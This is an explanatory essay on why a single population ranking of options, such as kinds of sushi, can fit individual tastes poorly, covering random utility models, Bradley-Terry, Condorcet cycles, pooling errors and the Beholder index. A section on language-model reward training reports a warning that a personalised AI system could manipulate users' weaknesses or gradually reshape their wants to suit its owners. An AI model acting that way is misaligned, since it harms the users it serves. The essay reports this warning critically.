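# Why population rankings and personalised preference models can disagree

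## Two rankings from one set of answers

Preference modelling is the study of what people like, based on their votes, ratings, comparisons and ranked lists. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists use it to find either a population ranking, which is one order of the options for a whole group, or individual preferences, which are the order one person would give. (Researchers call the options "alternatives", or "items" when people rate them.) The same answers can be used to find both, but the two orders can differ a good deal.

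Suppose five people rank three kinds of sushi:

| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aiko | sea urchin | tuna | shrimp |
| Ben | sea urchin | tuna | shrimp |
| Chloe | shrimp | tuna | sea urchin |
| Daniel | shrimp | tuna | sea urchin |
| Emi | tuna | shrimp | sea urchin |

Three of the five put tuna above shrimp, three put tuna above sea urchin, and three put shrimp above sea urchin. The majority order is therefore tuna, shrimp, sea urchin, and averaging each sushi's position gives the same result (1.8, 2.0 and 2.2). If the five have to share one platter, tuna is a reasonable choice. But only Emi's ranking matches the majority order, and the other four all put something else first.

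Kendall correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of alternatives that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Three kinds of sushi make three pairs. Aiko agrees with the group about tuna and shrimp but disagrees on both pairs that involve sea urchin, so her correlation with the group's order is (1 − 2)/3, or −0.33. Ben's is the same. Chloe and Daniel disagree with the group only about tuna and shrimp, so theirs is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33, and Emi's is 1. The average over the five is 0.2. No other single order would have a higher average, because the group's order matches the majority's preference on every pair.

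Some groups have no majority order. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), an economics paper on inconsistent choice, illustrates this with a paradox the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Suppose one person ranks x, y, z, a second y, z, x, and a third z, x, y. Two-thirds of them prefer x to y and two-thirds prefer y to z, but only one-third prefer x to z. Each person is consistent, but a researcher who treated the pooled proportions as the behaviour of one typical person would conclude that this person has circular preferences.

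Real groups are far more varied. Toshihiro Kamishima asked 5,000 people to rank ten kinds of sushi. The public archive PrefLib hosts the results as *Sushi Data (00014)* (2014), which lists a complete order with no ties for each person. In *Modelling rankings in R*, Turner, van Etten and colleagues (2018) counted 4,926 different orders among the 5,000, so whichever order an analyst picks for the group, at most 75 people gave it. But the count is a poor guide to how much tastes differ, because ten items allow more than 3.6 million orders and even people with very similar tastes would seldom match exactly.

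### Social choice and personalised choice

*Preference Elicitation For General Random Utility Models* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2013) treats social choice and personalised choice as separate goals. Social choice means making a joint decision for everybody. The paper's examples are voting, crowdsourcing and combinatorial auctions, in which people bid on bundles of goods. Personalised choice means learning what one person prefers, from a few of her own answers or from the answers of people like her, as recommender systems and tools for configuring products do. The paper's main contribution is an algorithm that picks whom to question next under either goal, but the underlying model is also useful because it contains both rankings.

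An older view of social choice allows only one ranking. Condorcet assumed that a true ranking exists and that each voter, comparing a pair, reports the true order with some probability above one half, so the votes are noisy measurements of that ranking. A year before the elicitation paper, Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2012), in *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice*, kept this view but gave every alternative its own score, so that voters could feel strongly about one pair and weakly about another. Each voter perceives the score plus a random error, which the paper calls "subjective noise". On that account, Aiko's liking for sea urchin is a mistake. This is reasonable when the question has a right answer, such as which of three bridges is the longest, but it is an odd way to describe someone's taste in food.

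### The utility equation

The 2013 model adds a term that lets people differ:

u_ij = δ_j + x_i B z_j + ε_ij

The utility u_ij is a number for how much person i likes alternative j when she answers. She ranks the alternatives from the highest u_ij to the lowest. The intrinsic utility δ_j is the same for everyone. The list x_i holds person i's recorded attributes, such as age, and z_j holds the alternative's attributes, such as price. The table B, which is also the same for everyone, holds a weight for each pairing of a personal attribute with an attribute of the alternative. The model draws the random noise ε_ij afresh for each person and each alternative.

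Take Aiko, with tuna and shrimp. Put every attribute on a scale where 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Aiko is 1 on age and 0.5 on income. Tuna is 1 on heaviness and 1 on price, and shrimp is −1 on heaviness and 0 on price. Let the weight for age with heaviness be −0.6, meaning that older people like heavy sushi less, let the weight for income with price be 0.4, and let the other two weights be zero. Aiko's personal term for tuna is then 1 × (−0.6) × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 = −0.4. For shrimp it is 1 × (−0.6) × (−1) + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. With illustrative values for the remaining terms:

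| Term | Tuna | Shrimp | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ_j | 1.0 | 0.3 | tuna |
| x_i B z_j | −0.4 | 0.6 | |
| δ_j + x_i B z_j | 0.6 | 0.9 | shrimp |
| ε_ij | 0.5 | −0.1 | |
| u_ij | 1.1 | 0.8 | tuna |

The population ranking orders items by δ_j, which puts tuna first. Aiko's individual ranking orders them by δ_j + x_i B z_j, which puts shrimp first. Her reported answer follows u_ij, which includes noise. This time the noise put tuna first, so her answer agrees with the population ranking but misstates her own preference.

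Ranking the δ_j gives the order of average utility only if each personal attribute averages zero across the group. If the average person has attributes x̄, then the average utility of alternative j is δ_j + x̄ B z_j, plus a constant shared by all alternatives. In a group where the average age and income matched Aiko's, tuna would average 0.6 and shrimp 0.9, but the δ_j would still put tuna first. The δ_j would then describe a hypothetical person whose attributes are all zero, who may resemble nobody in the group. The simulations by Azari Soufiani and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing attributes from a normal distribution with mean zero. An analyst with real ages can avoid it by subtracting the average age first. From here on, we assume the attributes are centred on zero.

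### Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce

Without the attributes, the equation becomes δ_j + ε_ij, which is the 2012 model. Two of the most widely used formulas in the field follow from it if the noise, ε_ij, has a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the high side.

For a pairwise comparison, an answer saying which of two alternatives a person prefers, the result is the Bradley-Terry model. Give each alternative a positive worth w = e^δ. The probability that a person prefers a to b is

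P(a over b) = w_a / (w_a + w_b)

Tuna has a δ of 1.0 and shrimp 0.3, so their worths are 2.72 and 1.35. The probability that a person picks tuna over shrimp is 2.72/(2.72 + 1.35), or 0.67. Equivalently, the log odds are the difference between the two δ values, here 0.7. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the formula to a 1928 paper on chess by Ernst Zermelo. Bradley and Terry did not know of that paper when they derived the formula again in 1952. It has since been used in areas ranging from wine tasting to the development of large language models.

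The Plackett-Luce model extends this to a whole ranking. It treats the ranking as a series of choices: a person picks her favourite from all the alternatives, then her favourite from those that remain, and so on. Suppose sea urchin has a δ of −0.2, and so a worth of 0.82. The probability of the order tuna, shrimp, sea urchin is

2.72/(2.72 + 1.35 + 0.82) × 1.35/(1.35 + 0.82) = 0.56 × 0.62 = 0.35

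With only two alternatives there is one choice to make, and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

Everyone in this population has the same underlying taste, yet the most likely order has a probability of only 0.35, so about two-thirds of people would report some other order. The five lists in the first table could have come from five people with the same taste. Differences between answers are therefore weak evidence of differences in taste, at least when each person answers once.

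Other noise distributions lead to other models. Normal noise gives the Thurstone-Mosteller model, and Hamilton and colleagues note that its fits are usually very similar to those of Bradley-Terry. But a 2012 paper by Azari Soufiani and colleagues found that, given enough data, models with normal noise fit full rankings from the sushi survey and a public election better than Plackett-Luce did on three of four measures. A better fit doesn't necessarily change the order of the δ_j, so the difference matters more for predicting the probability of an answer than for ranking.

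None of these models can recover the absolute size of the noise from choices alone. If every gap between the δ_j and the spread of the noise both doubled, every probability would stay the same, so a δ_j of 1.0 has meaning only relative to the noise. Analysts usually set the scale of the noise by convention. Bhat, Eluru and Copperman's *Flexible Model Structures for Discrete Choice Analysis* gives the variance of Gumbel noise as π²θ²/6, where θ is a scale parameter, and setting θ to 1 fixes the variance at about 1.64.

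### Shared, personal and noise

Many questions about taste need neither attributes nor a table of weights. A simpler form is enough:

answer = shared + personal + noise

The shared component is the part of an alternative's value that is the same for everyone. The personal component is the difference between a person's stable liking for the alternative and that shared value. Noise is whatever would change if the same person answered the same question again. Each component has a variance, a measure of how widely it spreads: s² for the shared component, p² for the personal component and σ² for noise. If the three are independent, the variance of the answers is s² + p² + σ². The population ranking orders the alternatives by the shared component, and an individual ranking orders them by the sum of the shared component and that person's personal component.

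These variances determine how well a perfect population ranking would match a typical member's ranking. When both stable components follow normal distributions, the expected Kendall correlation between the population ranking and one person's true ranking is (2/π) × arcsin √(s²/(s² + p²)). If s² and p² are equal, the correlation is 0.5, meaning the person and the population agree on the order of three in four pairs. If s² is a tenth of the sum, the correlation falls to about 0.2, as in the sushi example. The formula does not include noise, so even if enough answers are collected to average out the noise and establish the population ranking exactly, that ranking can still match individual members poorly.

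Psychologists use much the same split. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* separates what listeners agree on, what is specific to one listener, and residual error. It also sets aside some people's tendency to give high scores to everything. This may reflect real enthusiasm or just a habit of using the top of the scale. Either way, it raises all of a person's scores without changing her ranking, so it does not belong in p².

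Economists have a version of this model for a single value, such as the sure payment that someone considers as good as a particular gamble. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) models the response as a population mean, plus a stable deviation for each individual, plus decision noise. If the same stable preference underlies both direct choices between two options and stated valuations, the researchers' results imply that the choices are noisier, so σ² depends partly on the form of the question. But when they tested for that single stable preference, assuming normal distributions, they rejected it in roughly 80% of 84 groupings of experimental data. The rejections could be due to the assumption of normal distributions rather than to the preferences. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a personal component measured with one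 kind of question carries over unchanged to another.

*Dissecting the random component of utility*, a review article in *Marketing Letters*, points to considerable evidence that σ², the variance of the random part, differs between people and within the same person over time, so a single σ² is best read as an average.

Separating p² from σ² requires repeated ratings. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* estimates private taste in voices with a method that needs at least two sets of ratings from every rater. If Aiko ranks the sushi once and puts sea urchin first, her preference could be lasting or passing. If she puts it first again a month later, the preference is more likely to be lasting.

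Unlike the simple form, the 2013 equation personalises only through recorded attributes. Suppose Ben has the same age and income as Aiko but has disliked shrimp since childhood. His dislike is stable, and he would report it again next year, so the simple form includes it in the personal component. In the 2013 model, x_i B z_j is identical for Ben and Aiko, so both receive the same individual ranking, and Ben's dislike ends up in ε_ij.

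For example, suppose p² is 1.0, of which recorded attributes account for 0.3, and σ² is 0.5. The noise term of the 2013 model then has a variance of 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2, more than twice the true σ². That figure overstates how unreliable people are, because 0.7 of it is consistent personal taste. Collecting answers from more people would make the estimates of δ_j and B more precise but would not recover any of that 0.7.

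Azari Soufiani and colleagues were aware of this limit. They contrast their model with an earlier one by the economists Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes, which includes unobserved attributes, and leave such attributes to future work. Travel researchers have long faced the same problem. Some commuters care much more about time than others, for reasons that no survey records, and Bhat and colleagues warn that ignoring such differences can bias a model's estimates. They address this with the mixed logit, a model whose weights vary randomly from person to person. It can estimate how much a taste varies across a population, but estimating Ben's own taste still requires answers from him.

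## Deciding which ranking the decision needs

A population ranking can be unreliable because too few people have answered. Collecting more answers solves that problem, but even a reliable ranking can reveal almost nothing about what any one person wants.

Suppose 10,000 people say whether they prefer tuna or shrimp, and 52% say tuna. The standard error, which measures how much that figure would typically vary from one survey to the next, is √(0.52 × 0.48/10,000), or about half a percentage point. The result is four standard errors from a tie, so tuna is almost certainly more popular. But guessing "tuna" for each person will be right only 52% of the time. A million answers with the same split would be 40 standard errors from a tie, and the guess would still be right 52% of the time.

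Now suppose that everyone has the same slight preference for tuna over shrimp, and each person says "tuna" with a probability of 0.52. If 100 people answer, shrimp has about a 31% chance of getting more votes. The correct ranking is hard to establish, but it applies to everyone.

Both populations give the same 52%. *Is Complexity the Problem?* describes the same ambiguity in a 60% share, because every person might choose an option 60% of the time, or 60% of people might always choose it. One answer per person is not enough to distinguish these two cases.

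Surveying more people gives a more precise estimate of an alternative's shared value, but it doesn't bring that value closer to any one person's liking. In the simple form, if n people each rate an alternative once, their average rating differs from its shared value by an error with variance (p² + σ²)/n. With p² at 1.0, σ² at 0.5 and 10,000 people, that variance is 0.00015. The difference between the shared value and one person's own liking has variance p², which is still 1.0 however many other people answer.

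### How closely a population ranking fits one person

The formula given earlier for the expected Kendall correlation between a perfect population ranking and one person's true ranking comes from considering a single pair. Let D be the difference between tuna and shrimp in the shared component. Each shared value has variance s², so D has variance 2s². A person's own difference is G = D + E, where E is the difference between her two personal components and has variance 2p². The correlation between D and G is then

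r = 2s² / √(2s² × 2(s² + p²)) = √(s² / (s² + p²))

The shared share, s²/(s² + p²), is the fraction of stable taste that people have in common, and r is its square root.

The person agrees with the population about this pair when D and G have the same sign. If we scale D and G to the same variance, we can treat them as measurements of a random point on a plane. The point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. D is positive on one side of a line through the centre, and G is positive on one side of another line through the centre, at an angle of arccos r to the first. The signs differ only when the point falls in one of the two wedges between the lines, which take up arccos(r)/π of the circle. The probability of agreement is therefore 1 − arccos(r)/π, which equals 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. Doubling this probability and subtracting 1 gives the expected Kendall correlation, (2/π)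 × arcsin r.

The same method gives the expected correlation between two people chosen at random. Their differences have only D in common, so r equals the shared fraction of the variance rather than its square root.

| Shared share | Pairs on which a person agrees with the population | Expected Kendall correlation with the population | Expected Kendall correlation between two people |
|---|---|---|---|
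| 10% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 75% | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.80 | 0.71 |

The population ranking predicts someone's taste better than another person's ranking does, but it is only a good guide when people share much of their taste. About 65% of taste must be shared for the population ranking to be right about four pairs in five.

These figures are averages over pairs, and agreement is much higher for some pairs than for others. If s² and p² are both 1, about 92% of people agree with the population about two alternatives whose shared values differ by 2, but only 56% agree when the values differ by 0.2.

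The formula also assumes that the shared and personal components are normally distributed and independent, with the same variances for every alternative, and that one person's deviations are independent across alternatives. Real tastes often violate this last condition, since someone who dislikes raw tuna probably dislikes raw salmon too. The formula can also underestimate the average correlation when groups have opposite tastes. Suppose 90% of people share one set of values for the alternatives, and the other 10% have exactly the reverse. The shared component is then 0.8 times the majority's values, and the shared share is 0.64. The formula gives an expected correlation of 0.59, but the true average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1), or 0.80.

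### The gain from choosing separately

A low correlation does not by itself mean that personalising is worthwhile. That depends on whether people would be better off with different options. When there are two options, let z be the probability that a particular person prefers the first, given whatever is known about her. Offering everyone the more popular option satisfies a proportion max(E[z], 1 − E[z]) of people, where E stands for the average over the population. Choosing the likelier option for each person satisfies E[max(z, 1 − z)]. The gain from choosing separately is the difference:

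gain = E[max(z, 1 − z)] − max(E[z], 1 − E[z])

| Population | Satisfied by one option for all | Satisfied by separate choices | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal groups, z = 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Two equal groups, z = 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Everyone has z = 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0 |
| 52% have z = 1 and 48% have z = 0 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.48 |

The difference in tastes between the groups at 0.9 and 0.6 would be highly significant in a large enough survey. But the first option is the better choice for both, so knowing which group someone belongs to would not change what to offer her. It would change the offer if the groups were at 0.9 and 0.2. The last two rows are the populations behind the 52% majority, and they have very different gains.

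The gain cannot be negative, because someone who knows every z can still choose the same option for everybody. *From Correctness to Preference* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) states a similar result for AI agents that carry out tasks for users: optimising for each user is never worse than optimising for all of them together. One of its examples is a one-day trip to Tokyo, for which one user might want museums and another anime.

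In practice, nobody knows z exactly, and personalising on a poor estimate can be worse than not personalising at all. Suppose a restaurant asks each customer once and from then on serves whatever she said. In the group with z = 0.6, her answer matches what she wants on another day with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52. In the group with z = 0.9, the probability is 0.82. The average is 0.67, so the restaurant would do better to serve everyone the first option, which satisfies 0.75. For the groups at 0.9 and 0.2, following the answers satisfies 0.75, while serving everyone the first option satisfies 0.55. Asking once therefore achieves two-thirds of the gain that would come from knowing z exactly.

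This measure also gives a mild preference the same weight as a strong one. If one customer is allergic to shrimp and another finds it slightly dull, each counts as one person who prefers tuna. Where strength matters, the calculation should use utilities. It should take the average of each person's highest utility and subtract the highest average utility that any single option achieves.

### Preferences that belong to nobody

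So far the population has had a ranking that fits some of its members better than others. But a group can also have a pattern of preferences that none of its members has, as in Condorcet's paradox. Here is a version with three kinds of sushi:

| Diner | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sea urchin | shrimp | squid |
| 2 | shrimp | squid | sea urchin |
| 3 | squid | sea urchin | shrimp |

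The majority prefers sea urchin to shrimp, shrimp to squid, and squid to sea urchin, so no single ranking can match all three preferences. If the diners vote on two kinds and then put the winner against the third, the result depends on which pair they start with. Squid wins if they start with sea urchin and shrimp, but sea urchin wins if they start with shrimp and squid.

The same thing can happen without a cycle when an analyst combines several majority views into a description of a typical person. Regenwetter, Robinson and Wang give an example from gambling research in *Are you an exception to your favorite decision theory?* Psychologists often describe people as having a "fourfold pattern": they avoid risk when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely, and seek it when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely. Suppose the four parts of the pattern hold for 88%, 80%, 78% and 87% of people respectively.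 The proportion who show all four could then be anywhere from 33% to 78%. If the four parts were independent, it would be 48%, so most people would be exceptions to the pattern.

Medians have the same weakness. Regenwetter and colleagues constructed seven imaginary people whose median parameters match those that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992 for cumulative prospect theory, an influential model of choices between gambles. They also match the published median responses to six questions about losses. All seven obey the theory's equations, yet each lacks at least one of the traits the theory is famous for, such as feeling losses more strongly than gains.

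Chen, Regenwetter and Davis-Stober (2021) conclude in *Collective Choice May Tell Nothing About Anyone’s Individual Preferences* that testing theories of individual choice on pooled data can give the wrong answer. People who all follow one theory may, as a group, appear to follow a competing one, or a version of the right theory with quite different practical implications. Repeating the study, recruiting more people or measuring more carefully would not reveal the mistake, because the pooled data really do have the misleading pattern.

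In their 2021 paper, Regenwetter and colleagues use choices between earlier and later rewards as their example. They warn that logit and probit models, the families that include Bradley-Terry and Thurstone-Mosteller, may reveal nothing about any individual's preference. A small calculation shows how pooling can mislead a researcher studying such choices. Suppose half of a group values a reward a year away at 90% of its immediate value, and the other half values it at 50%. Each half applies its own percentage again for every further year, which economists call exponential discounting.

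Offer them £100 now or £130 in a year. The patient half values the £130 at £117 and waits, while the impatient half values it at £65 and takes the £100. If both payments move ten years into the future, everyone makes the same choice as before. But the average valuations behave differently:

| Choice | Average value of £100 | Average value of £130 a year later |
|---|---|---|
| £100 now or £130 in 1 year | £100.00 | £91.00 |
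| £100 in 10 years or £130 in 11 years | £17.48 | £20.43 |

A researcher who treated these averages as one person's valuations would conclude that the person is impatient today but plans to be patient later. That pattern is the usual sign of hyperbolic discounting, but neither half of the group discounts that way. The reversal happens because the impatient half places almost no value on money ten years away, so the patient half determines which average is higher. Gollier and Zeckhauser (2003) prove a related result for groups that share resources efficiently. If members become less averse to risk as they grow richer, the "representative agent" who stands for the group discounts hyperbolically even when every member discounts exponentially.

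This reversal depends on how preferences are pooled, since a count of choices would show half the group waiting in both cases. *Boundedly rational expected utility theory* describes another reversal that comes from averaging valuations. If researchers average how much people would pay for each of two measures that reduce risk, the measure with the higher average can change when all the probabilities are scaled up or down, even if every individual is consistent.

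Counting choices creates other problems. In an experiment on snacks analysed in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, 84% of choices favoured KitKat over M&M's and 58% favoured M&M's over Fruit Snacks. A Bradley-Terry model that fitted both figures exactly would predict that 88% of choices favour KitKat over Fruit Snacks. The actual figure was 61%. One might conclude that KitKat and Fruit Snacks are unusually hard to compare, but a mixture of people with fixed rankings explains all three figures:

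| Share of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 58% | KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks |
| 23% | Fruit Snacks, KitKat, M&M's |
| 16% | Fruit Snacks, M&M's, KitKat |
| 3% | KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's |

This shows that the pooled figures give no reason to think anyone found the comparison difficult, though it does not prove that the participants had those rankings. The paper's statistical test gave a similar result for this experiment and for another on judging the similarity of images. In both, differences between people were enough to explain the apparent inconsistencies.

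Still, pooled data can sometimes rule out differing tastes as the explanation. Suppose 90% of choices favour A over B, 90% favour B over C, and only 60% favour A over C. If everyone had a fixed ranking, at least 80% of people would rank A above B and B above C, and so would choose A over C. *Is Complexity the Problem?* shows that differing tastes can't explain this pattern even if people choose randomly, as long as each person's choices depend only on how much she likes each option. The pattern could arise if A and C are hard to compare.

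Psychologists have debated since the 1950s whether pooled data can test laws about individuals, as Erdfelder, Quevedo Pütter and Schnuerch (2024) recount in *On aggregation invariance of multinomial processing tree models*. In some cases pooled data clearly can. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that majority choices are informative when everyone has the same underlying preference and their choices differ only through errors. *Small is beautiful*, a defence of studies with few participants, gives an example from research on quick decisions. A standard model of response times usually gives similar results whether researchers fit it to group averages or fit it to each person and then average the results, because the distribution of times has a similar shape from person to person. The paper still recommends checking individuals.

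A researcher who wants to explain individual choices therefore needs evidence that pooling is safe for the particular theory and data, and a large sample cannot replace that evidence. But for someone making a decision for the whole group, the pooled preferences may be exactly what matters.

### Personal preferences or a common choice

The case for personal preferences has become prominent in work on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Developers commonly ask people to compare pairs of responses and use their choices to train a reward model, which scores new responses. They then train the language model to get high scores. Gârbacea (2026) objects in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that a single reward model serves an "average user" who may not exist. If 60% of people prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats,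 the model will learn to be direct, and the 40% will keep getting answers that suit them badly. The same person could also be in the minority on length, formality and detail.

Gârbacea also cites Arrow's impossibility theorem, by which no method of combining rankings can always satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. She acknowledges that the theorem does not apply directly to reward models, which use numerical scores, but uses it to argue that every way of combining preferences involves a value judgement. Her argument is a good reason to be open about the method, but a weaker reason to avoid combining preferences altogether, since some decisions cannot be made separately for each person.

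Gârbacea's example of the 60% majority is ambiguous in the same way as the 52% one. If the same 60% of people always want direct answers, choosing separately for each person could satisfy everyone, a gain of 0.40. If every user wants direct answers 60% of the time, depending on the question or their mood, knowing who is asking doesn't help, and a system would need to know about the occasion instead. Gârbacea calls personalisation a Pareto improvement, meaning it helps people with unusual preferences without making anyone else worse off. This is true if the system knows what each person wants, but as the restaurant example shows, guessing from a few answers can leave people worse off.

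One of the six objections she considers is that current models already satisfy hundreds of millions of people. She replies that satisfied users have never tried the alternative, and that overall satisfaction can hide a badly served minority. This is a fair answer, but experiments on personalised models will have to show how large the benefit would be. Another objection is that a separate model for every user would cost too much and need too much data. She points to methods that add a small set of adjustable parameters for each user to one common model, including a system that serves thousands of these additions from a single graphics processor. This largely answers the worry about computing costs, but she accepts that learning what a new user wants remains difficult.

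A more fundamental objection is that preferences are too unstable to learn, because they change with mood, context and how a question is asked. Gârbacea replies that some preferences, such as communication style, are relatively stable, while others, such as how much risk to accept, should vary with the situation. She offers no measurements to support this division. In terms of the simple form, her reply assumes that p² is large compared with σ² for style, an assumption that has to be tested by measurement.

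Critics also say that developers should improve basic abilities before personalising. Gârbacea answers that the two need not compete, and that a model which misjudges a user's expertise has failed that user however well it does on tests. The remaining objections concern society. Regulators may find it hard to apply common standards if every user has a differently behaved model, and a model that knows a person's weaknesses could manipulate that person. Gârbacea argues that imposing majority preferences on everyone is also manipulative. The comparison is strained, because a model that gives everyone the same answer cannot exploit one person's particular fears. But she also takes the danger seriously, and warns that a system might gradually change what people want to suit its owners. A better match with users' preferences would then no longer show that the system was serving them well.

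Gârbacea's solution to both problems is "bounded personalisation". Tone, length and format could vary freely, value-laden topics would need safeguards, and factual accuracy and protection from harm would be the same for everyone. The dividing line is whether a behaviour affects other people. This is sensible, but even a strongly personalised system would depend on some joint decisions, because someone has to decide where the line falls and the answer has to apply to everybody. She proposes making these decisions through open deliberation, similar to the way legal systems make rules for people with different values.

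Some choices can only be made jointly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives policies and electoral candidates as examples. *Collective choice with known preferences* (Osborne, 2025) starts with a group whose members disagree but must choose one alternative. If there are two alternatives, majority voting is the only method that has all of a short list of attractive properties. With three or more, an important question is whether there is a Condorcet winner, an alternative that beats each of the others in a head-to-head vote.

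A Condorcet winner can be a good choice for the group without being anybody's favourite. Return to the three diners in the cycle, and add tuna as everyone's second choice:

| Diner | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sea urchin | tuna | shrimp | squid |
| 2 | shrimp | tuna | squid | sea urchin |
| 3 | squid | tuna | sea urchin | shrimp |

Tuna beats each of the other three by two votes to one. It also has the best average position, so it ranks first by Borda score. Tuna would again suit a shared platter, but a waiter who used this result to guess each diner's favourite would be wrong all three times. That would be a serious fault in a recommender system, but it doesn't matter when choosing a platter to share.

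Even when people could choose separately, a common choice can be better if they want the same thing and disagree only about how to get it. The economist Charles Manski studies this case in *When consensus choice dominates individualism* (2010). For example, three neighbours with identical gardens might think the right amount of fertiliser is 2, 4 and 9 scoops, when it is actually 6 and the damage is the square of the error. If each follows her own belief, the damage is 16, 4 and 9, an average of 9.7. If all three use the average of their beliefs, 5 scoops, the damage to each garden is 1. The neighbours choose differently only because they are mistaken about the right amount, so personalising to their choices would preserve their mistakes.

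Other decisions fall between a single choice for everyone and a separate one for each person. Suppose a caterer can offer only two dishes to 100 guests. Sixty guests rank tuna first, salmon second and cucumber rolls third, while the other 40 rank them in the opposite order. The majority order is tuna, salmon, cucumber. If the caterer serves the top two, 40 guests get their second choice, but serving tuna and cucumber would give everyone their first. To choose a good menu, the caterer needs to know which preferences occur together in the same people, and the population ranking doesn't include that information.

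## Measuring how much taste is shared

A researcher can measure how much of a population's taste is shared by asking a group of people to rate the same items on two occasions. Comparing the two rounds separates lasting preference from noise, so the researcher can split the differences between ratings into four parts.

Suppose people rate sushi from 1 to 7 in two rounds, and the average of all the ratings is 4. Aiko gives tuna a 6 and then a 7, so her average for tuna is 6.5.

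| Part | What it means here | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Item | The average rating for tuna is 4.5 | +0.5 |
| Person | Aiko's average rating for all sushi is 5 | +1.0 |
| Person-by-item | Aiko rates tuna 6.5, but the averages above predict only 5.5 | +1.0 |
| Noise | Her two ratings fall on either side of 6.5 | −0.5, then +0.5 |

Across the whole survey, the item variance is s², the person-by-item variance is p² and the noise variance is σ².

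The researcher first estimates σ² from the differences between the two rounds. Each difference contains the noise from two ratings, so σ² is half the average squared difference, after removing any general rise or fall between rounds. The researcher then estimates p² as the variance of the person-by-item figures minus σ²/2, the noise variance that remains after averaging two ratings. Finally, s² is the variance of the item averages minus (p² + σ²/2)/n, which is the variance that arises because only n people took part. Standard statistical software does all of this in one step.

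The shared share, s²/(s² + p²), leaves out the person part because it cannot change anyone's ranking. Aiko's generosity might help predict whether she will eat sushi at all, but not which sushi she will choose.

Suppose the four variances turn out to be these:

| Part | Variance |
|---|---|
| Item | 0.2 |
| Person | 0.3 |
| Person-by-item | 0.3 |
| Noise | 0.2 |

Shared taste accounts for 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3), or 40%, of the variance once noise is excluded. With only one round, the person-by-item part and the noise would have been counted together as personal taste, with a variance of 0.5. The shared part would then have appeared to be 0.2/0.7, or 29%, making taste look more personal than it is. Two-fifths of the apparently personal part would have been noise, which no system could learn to predict.

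Correlations give the same answer. Across items, one person's ratings have a variance of 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.7. Two people share only the item part, so their ratings correlate at 0.2/0.7, or 0.29. One person's ratings in the two rounds share both the item and person-by-item parts, so they correlate at 0.5/0.7, or 0.71. Dividing the first correlation by the second gives 0.40. If people rated each item only once in an old survey, a small follow-up that measures the second correlation is enough to correct the result.

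Any report of the share of taste that people have in common should always include that second correlation, known as the retest correlation. Variances of 0.02 for items, 0.03 for person-by-item and 0.95 for noise also give a share of 40%, but the retest correlation is then only 0.05, which means people barely have consistent preferences.

People also differ in how much of the scale they use. If Aiko rates three items 7, 4 and 1 and Ben rates them 5, 4 and 3, they rank the items the same way, but their ratings still produce a person-by-item difference in the calculation. Rescaling each person's ratings to the same spread removes this difference. It also removes any real difference in how strongly people feel, so it makes sense when only the order matters.

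### The Beholder index

The psychologist Johannes Hönekopp used this method to study whether beauty is in the eye of the beholder. Hönekopp (2006), in *Once more*, reported three experiments on facial attractiveness, with varied sets of faces and raters. The raters saw all the faces briefly, to get a sense of the range, and then scored them on a seven-point scale. They scored each face twice. He summarised the results with the Beholder index, which is the private part of taste as a fraction of the whole. It has two versions:

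b₁ = p² / (s² + p²)

b₂ = (p² + v) / (s² + p² + v)

Here v is the person variance. The first version, b₁, treats a generous rater as someone who only uses higher numbers, while the second, b₂, treats her as someone who finds more faces attractive. The proportion of taste that is shared is 1 − b₁. In the sushi example, b₁ is 0.60 and b₂ is 0.75.

Hönekopp concluded that private taste is about as powerful as shared taste. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* (Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie, 2018) gives b₁ as 0.49 in his first experiment. When women judged men, b₁ was 0.37 but b₂ was 0.53, so private taste had the larger role only if differences in raters' generosity counted as private taste. For ranking, b₁ is the relevant figure.

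This conclusion contradicted most earlier research, which had presented standards of attractiveness as largely shared. Hönekopp argued that researchers had misread a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. Alpha measures how reliable the average of a group's ratings is. If n people use the scale with the same spread, and any two of them have an average correlation of r, then

α = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

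Alpha therefore rises with the number of people, even if they agree no more than before. In the sushi example r is 0.29, which gives an alpha of 0.80 with 10 people and 0.95 with 50. An alpha of 0.90 takes 80 people if r is only 0.10.

Kramer and colleagues asked ten students to rate how much each of 200 photographs of strangers and celebrities resembled the student's own mother or father. The students had different parents, so they had little reason to agree, and their average correlation for the strangers' faces was just 0.08. Alpha was still 0.48. With 80 students and the same average correlation, it would have been 0.87.

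A high alpha is good evidence for a population ranking, since it means that another group of the same size would probably produce almost the same averages, but it is not evidence about individuals. *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, a study of photographs, reported a correlation of 0.976 between the average beauty ratings of random halves of the participants, but an average correlation of only 0.40 between pairs of individual participants.

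### Faces, paintings and landscapes

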